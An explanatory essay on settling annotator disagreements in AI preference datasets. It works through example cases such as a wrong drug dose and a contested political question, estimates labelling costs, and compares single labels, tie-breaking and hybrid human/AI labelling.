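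An adjudicator can check whether an answer breaks a style rule against long lists. But if the guidance is to write in the style the user prefers, the right answer depends on what that user actually prefers. A panel can check whether annotators missed a clue in the conversation, but if there is no clue, its members are guessing too.

Mowshowitz finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it still combines a few firm limits with many adjustable defaults. Five values alone might work no better than the short definition in the hate speech experiment, but they come with many pages of rules and examples. A developer could measure the effect of the change by having one group of annotators use the old version and another use the new one to label the same pairs.

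Guidance that relies on judgment could also make adjudication more useful. OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution, which can't cover every case, so court rulings fill the gaps. A panel that settles the dispute about the angry email could publish its reasons as an example for later annotators. But the panel would be making a rule, and the annotators it overruled would not have been wrong when they chose. OpenAI's staff report that they can often agree once they write down a trade-off precisely, but people who work for the same company may agree more easily than its users would.

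### A wrong drug dose

Suppose seven out of ten annotators prefer an answer that confidently recommends ten times the safe dose of a common painkiller to one that gives the correct dose in clumsy prose. The opposing views agree here, because Xu and colleagues would also call this choice an error if the seven had overlooked the dose. A pharmacist should decide, regardless of the size of the majority, and has the authority to do so because anyone can check the decision against published guidance.

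An annotator might notice that an answer gives the wrong dose and still prefer it for its clear layout. The preference is sincere, and perspectivists would have a reason to record it. But a developer shouldn't train a medical adviser on it, because the annotator isn't the one who would take the drug. Cases are harder when the right dose depends on something that isn't in the prompt, such as the patient's weight or kidney function. A pharmacist can then say what information is missing and which answer includes a question about it, but can't declare one dose correct.

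### A blunt reply and a gentle one

If a user with a hopeless business plan writes "be brutal", then of a blunt reply and a gentle one, only the blunt reply follows the instruction. An annotator who chooses the gentle reply has either missed the instruction or substituted their own taste, so an adjudicator can rightly correct the label. Without such an instruction or any other clue, only the user can say which reply they wanted.

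Some gentle replies are wrong whatever the user's taste. In the March account of the Spec, OpenAI explains that the model should be polite but should not tell white lies that amount to flattery and work against the user's interest. A reply that calls the hopeless plan promising breaks this rule, and a panel could check replies for such lies. When both replies are honest, the developer still needs a default for users who express no preference. A survey of users would be a better basis for that default than a senior annotator's taste, and the developer would have to choose between following the majority and looking for a compromise, as in the Borda example.

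### A contested political question

Chua and colleagues' study of AI answers in Malaysia cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians about the country's privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups). Of those surveyed, 49% supported keeping the privileges and 48% supported equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73% wanted to keep the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia favoured equal treatment.

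Suppose annotators compare two replies, one arguing for keeping the privileges and the other for equal treatment, and each chooses the one they agree with. A panel of three drawn at random from the Malay respondents would vote to keep the privileges about 82% of the time, while a panel of three from East Malaysia would vote for equal treatment about 72% of the time. Neither vote shows what is just, and no expert has the authority to settle the question for everyone else. Keeping the split in the data is more honest, but a system that reproduced it would argue for each side about half the time.

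OpenAI avoids taking a position by setting a rule about how to answer. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes an earlier version of the Spec, which required the model to represent significant viewpoints from reliable sources "without imposing an editorial stance". The October version keeps objectivity as a default. A user can explicitly ask for one side's argument, but the model shouldn't offer it just because it guesses the user would like it. Under this rule, an annotator who rewards a reply for matching the user's apparent politics is wrong, even if the user would have liked the reply.

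Annotators can check whether a reply gets its facts right and describes both sides fairly. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes an automated version of this check, which uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics and looks for five types of bias. But someone has to decide which viewpoints are significant and which sources are reliable, and people's politics affect those decisions too.

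The company that writes the rule also decides how much balance a question deserves. OpenAI acknowledges that some moral questions have no single answer everyone can accept, and says it doesn't want to judge morality for society at large. It can't avoid this entirely, since deciding to present two sides of one question and only one side of another is a moral judgment. An adjudicator employed by the company can rule on whether a label follows its policy, but has no special authority to decide whether the policy is fair. Constantin reports that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the new Spec. Public comments tend to come from people with strong views, so a representative assembly of the kind Conitzer and colleagues describe would be a better way to find out what everyone else would accept.

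## What adjudicating a preference dataset costs

Adjudication is expensive mainly because several people have to read the same pair of answers. The estimates below are for a developer who wants labels for 100,000 pairs. They assume that every judgment takes three minutes, two annotators disagree on 27% of pairs (as in the earlier examples), and the pairs cost nothing to produce.

### A budget for 100,000 comparisons

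Collecting one label per pair takes 5,000 hours. Collecting two takes 10,000 hours and leaves 27,000 disputes. Having a third annotator settle each dispute adds 1,350 hours, and having three people review each one instead adds 4,050.

The developer could also keep single labels for training and adjudicate only a separate test set of 2,000 pairs. Three annotators would need a combined 300 hours to label the test set. If each errs independently on 16% of pairs, all three would agree on about 60% of them (0.84³ + 0.16³). Having three people review each of the other 806 pairs would take another 121 hours, bringing the total, including the training labels, to about 5,420 hours.

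The table converts hours to money using two published pay rates. Schaekermann and colleagues paid crowd workers about $6 an hour in their 2018 study of crowd discussion ($1 for each of four 15-minute stages, plus $2 for finishing all four) and paid experts $37.50 an hour in their later sleep study. In the last column, crowd workers give the first labels and experts do the rest, including all the work on the test set.

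| Procedure | Hours | Crowd workers only | Experts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | 5,000 | $30,000 | $187,500 | $30,000 |
| Two labels, third person breaks ties | 11,350 | $68,100 | $425,600 | $110,600 |
| Two labels, three people review each dispute | 14,050 | $84,300 | $526,900 | $211,900 |
| One label, plus adjudicated test set | 5,420 | $32,500 | $203,300 | $45,800 |

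Both rates are several years old, and $6 was below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. Many specialists also cost more than sleep technologists, so the ratios are more dependable than the dollar amounts. At a single pay rate, reviewing every dispute with three people costs 2.8 times as much as collecting single labels, while the adjudicated test set adds only 8%.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* estimates its cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, with each pair taking ten seconds to five minutes. Three minutes at $6 an hour comes to $0.30, which is within that range. But some annotators were authors who worked without pay, so a company would probably spend more.

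The time each judgment takes matters as much as the hourly rate. The 36 sleep experts worked for an estimated three hours each. Together they gave about 31,000 first labels and reviewed 4,543 disputes in up to three rounds, or roughly ten seconds per judgment. At the same hourly rate, a three-minute preference comparison costs 18 times as much, so a procedure that is affordable for sleep recordings may be too expensive for long AI answers.

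The number of labels corrected by the extra spending depends on whether annotators make the same mistakes. If their errors are independent, the third annotator lowers the share of wrong labels from 16% to 6.9%, as calculated earlier. That is about 9,100 corrections for 6,350 extra hours, or 42 minutes each. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, there are fewer disputes to settle and only about 1,500 corrections, at 3.7 hours each. Stroke trials spent far more, about £1,600 per corrected outcome, but correcting a stroke outcome also matters much more than correcting a preference label.

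### Recruiting, rubrics and delay

Training annotators adds little time to a large project. If 50 people each practised for 90 minutes, as the three psychiatrists did, training would take 75 hours. Keeping people available for a discussion is harder. In the crowd study, only 78% of workers completed all four stages, despite reminders. The researchers excluded 110 of 418 groups because too few members or no dissenters remained. If a similar share of a developer's reviews, including repeats, had to be redone in full, the 4,050 hours would rise to about 5,500.

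The sleep researchers found live discussion impractical to schedule on a large scale, even by video, so their experts took turns. Taking turns means each expert has to wait for the previous one to finish.

A rubric can cost more to develop than the labels made with it. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two education experts who developed a codebook, a detailed set of labelling rules, for 29 kinds of remark that mathematics tutors make. Each expert estimated spending about 300 hours on the project over six months. At $37.50 an hour, their time would cost $22,500, compared with $15,800 for the adjudicated test set. Their hours also include labelling almost 4,900 remarks, so the rules alone cost less. A rubric costs the same regardless of how many pairs it covers, so $22,500 works out to about $0.23 per pair for 100,000 pairs and $11 per pair for 2,000.

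Delay may matter more than money, because the developer may have replaced the model whose answers people were comparing by the time a slow project finishes. The Skywork team had fewer than 20 annotators, who labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week over about nine months. At that pace, labelling 100,000 pairs once would take 33 to 50 weeks, and labelling them twice with a tie-breaker would take 76 to 114. A larger team would be faster but would need more training and supervision.

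### More comparisons or more labels for each

In the 11,350 hours it takes to label 100,000 pairs twice and break ties, annotators could instead label 227,000 pairs once. Under the earlier (1 - 2e)² rule for random errors, a single label with a 16% error rate is worth 0.46 of a perfect label, and a tie-broken label with a 6.9% error rate is worth 0.74. The single labels are therefore worth about 105,000 perfect labels in total, compared with 74,000 for the tie-broken labels.

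Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved a similar result for comparing two classifiers. With a large enough budget, the best way to find the more accurate classifier is to collect one label per item. A numerical search of more than four billion combinations of settings suggested the same is true for small budgets.

For example, suppose one reward model picks the right answer on 75% of pairs and another on 70%, with independent errors, and annotators err 16% of the time. A test that uses 600 labels on 600 pairs identifies the better model about 91% of the time. A test that uses them on 200 pairs, with a majority vote of three labels per pair, identifies it about 83% of the time. The vote makes the label for each pair more accurate, but not by enough to make up for testing 400 fewer pairs.

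Other research also favours spreading labels over more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of AI systems were more stable when people rated each document once than when they rated half as many documents twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which used three datasets of emotion labels, found that spreading a fixed budget over many items beat concentrating it on a few at all 15 budgets tested, and significantly at 14. Extra labels on the same item helped predict how a panel would label it, but the second extra label helped only a third to two fifths as much as the first.

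Dorner and Hardt's result has exceptions that matter for preference data, and one arises when new items are expensive. Under the assumptions above, tie-broken labels are the better purchase if each new pair costs more to produce than an annotator earns in a little over three minutes. A pair of chatbot answers to an existing prompt probably costs less than that, but a realistic medical case that a doctor has to write costs more.

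Another exception is error that favours the worse model. The theorem assumes that an annotator is more likely than not to label each item correctly. If most annotators miss a false claim, a reward model that also misses it will score higher than one that catches it, however many such pairs the test contains. The majority-vote labels of Krause and colleagues similarly hid an improvement in their software.

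This is the main reason to adjudicate a test set. Adjudication takes 421 hours, enough to collect 8,420 single labels, which would rank two models more reliably if all errors were random. But random errors also make it hard to tell how good a model is. If 16% of test labels are wrong, a perfect reward model scores only 84%, and the test can't show whether a model fails on 1% of pairs or 5%. *Efficient model performance evaluation using a combination of expert and crowd-sourced labels* proposes a statistical model that combines both kinds of label. Its estimates are less biased than those from crowd labels alone and less variable than those from a few expert labels.

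The evidence on training is more mixed. Dorner and Hardt cite one study in which collecting several labels per item worked better for decision trees when labels were very noisy, and a later one in which collecting single labels on more items worked better for language models when label errors were realistic. But more data doesn't always help. When the Skywork team added 12 million unchecked preference pairs to a small starting set, the model barely improved, while adding checked pairs improved it steadily.

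The size of the budget also affects whether to buy expert labels. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) tested this by training language models on five tasks with known answers, pricing good labels at $1 and weak ones at $0.10. Up to $64, buying only weak labels worked best. Between $256 and about $1,000, a mixture worked best. Above that, buying only good labels worked best, because there were enough of them to bring the model close to its maximum performance. The thresholds will differ for preference data, and on matters of taste an expert's label isn't necessarily better.

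A developer who wants to record how people disagree needs many opinions on each pair. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated tests based on five sets of human labels, on subjects such as toxicity and chatbot safety. Each simulation compared a model that labelled items as people do with a noisier one. When the test counted only matches with the most popular label, one or two people per item worked best in four of the five sets. When it compared the whole distribution of labels, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough to tell the models apart, with 40 to 240 people per item.

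*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) concludes from this work that a test often needs more than ten people per item to capture the range of opinion. The simulations don't firmly establish that number. For the toxicity data, 1,000 labels at 120 per comment cover only about eight comments. Eight can be enough in the simulation because the weaker model is noisier on every comment. But a real reward model might judge recipes well and drug doses badly, and a test with eight pairs could easily miss that. When Pandita and colleagues instead looked for the most precise estimate of the difference between the models, one to eight people per item was best for the same kind of test.

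### Sending the doubtful cases to people

Developers can save money by letting AI models label most pairs and asking people to label the rest. In *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a language model labels every pair, and the developer trains a reward model on those labels. The method keeps labels that the reward model's scores strongly support and automatically reverses those they strongly contradict. People label pairs whose scores fall in between, and the cycle repeats with a new reward model. On two public datasets, the method matched full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human work, which would be 300 to 350 hours in the budget above.

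Another method chooses pairs by their features, such as the length of the prompt. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform when trained on different mixtures of human and AI labels. The chosen mixtures beat all-human and all-AI labels by 7% to 13% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, reports that about 37% of the human labels in MultiPref were enough to beat the full human set.

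Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need human labels, while very complex ones may be as hard for people as for the AI. The saving is partly specific to RewardBench, because the method chose mixtures of human and AI labels by their predicted scores on that test. RewardBench has one correct answer per pair, so it can't show whether replacing 63% of the human labels removed minority preferences.

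He and colleagues used disagreement between AI models to choose which remarks experts should label. Six models from different companies applied an early version of the tutoring codebook to 6,595 remarks. Software then scored how evenly the labels for each remark were spread, from 0 if all six models agreed to 1 if all six differed. The two experts each labelled 60 disputed remarks and explained their choices, without seeing the models' labels. Another model used their explanations to rewrite the codebook.

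With the rewritten codebook, the combined AI labels matched the experts' earlier labels on 64.9% of 4,032 other remarks, compared with 53.4% for the early codebook and 57.8% for the version the experts had refined over six months. The labelling took each expert about 2.8 hours. Having them approve or edit rules the AI proposed raised accuracy to 53.7% at most, so explaining difficult cases was a much better use of their time.

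This is a promising way to improve a rubric, but the study doesn't show that six hours can replace 600. The experts did the short task after months of studying similar remarks, and they had already tried two other versions of it. The study also had no comparison group of randomly chosen remarks, so the improvement may come from the experts' written reasons rather than from choosing disputed cases.

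### Errors that all the models share

Selecting cases by disagreement misses the errors that all the models share. If all six models prefer a confident answer with the wrong drug dose, their disagreement score is 0 and no expert sees the pair. Suppose the models' combined labels are wrong on 10,000 of 100,000 pairs, and at least one model disagrees with the combined label on 6,000 of those. Even if experts correct all 6,000, the other 4,000 labels stay wrong, and they look like the most reliable in the dataset because every model agreed on them.

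Results from He et al. suggest that agreement between models is only a rough guide to accuracy. In the one-third of categories where the models disagreed least, the AI labels had an F1 score of 0.66 with the early codebook and 0.73 with the best one. Some mismatches with the experts' labels may be the experts' mistakes. The researchers used models from different companies because models from the same company gave more similar labels, but models from different companies may still share errors if they learned from similar text.

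An AI system that checks another's labels can also miss errors. *ACT as Human* (2025) tested a method in which an AI critic chose labels for people to correct. Even when people could check as many labels as the first model had got wrong, some errors remained because the critic had missed them. Allowing 10% more human checks nearly removed the resulting loss in performance on four of six datasets. Extra checks help if the critic ranked the missed errors just below the cut-off, but not if it rated them as very likely to be correct.

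As with human annotators, the remedy is to review some of the agreed pairs. If 1% of those labels are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one error, and one expert can read the sample in 15 hours. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues also check confident labels, but they use less than 0.1% of the data, which is enough to notice a general mismatch with the user's preferences but not a rare error. If 200 of 100,000 pairs concern drug doses, a random sample of 100 has an 82% chance of containing none of them. A developer who cares about doses should sample those pairs separately.

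### What a wrong label would cost

On a disputed pair with a right answer, one tie-breaker is wrong 16% of the time, and a majority vote of three is wrong 6.9% of the time if their errors are independent. The two extra opinions cost $0.60 at the crowd rate, so they are worth buying if a wrong label would cost the developer more than about $7. At the expert rate they cost $3.75, which raises the threshold to about $41.

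A wrong training label on an ordinary question will rarely do $41 of damage, so the money is usually better spent on more pairs. A test label can be worth more because the developer reuses it for every model. If the developer relies on the test to decide whether a medical model is safe to release, a wrong label could cost far more.

Adjudicating a disagreement about tone has no value in this calculation, since neither label is wrong. A developer who wants to know how users split could instead ask 20 people about each of 500 pairs, which would take 500 hours. Each split would still be uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, but the average across similar pairs would be much more precise.

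It is worth having experts review every pair that involves a drug dose, including those the first annotators agreed on. Two pharmacists could read all 200 dose pairs in a combined 20 hours, which would cost $3,000 even at $150 an hour. Having experts review every dispute in the dataset would add about $182,000 to the cost of single crowd labels, and would still miss any wrong dose that both of the first annotators had accepted.
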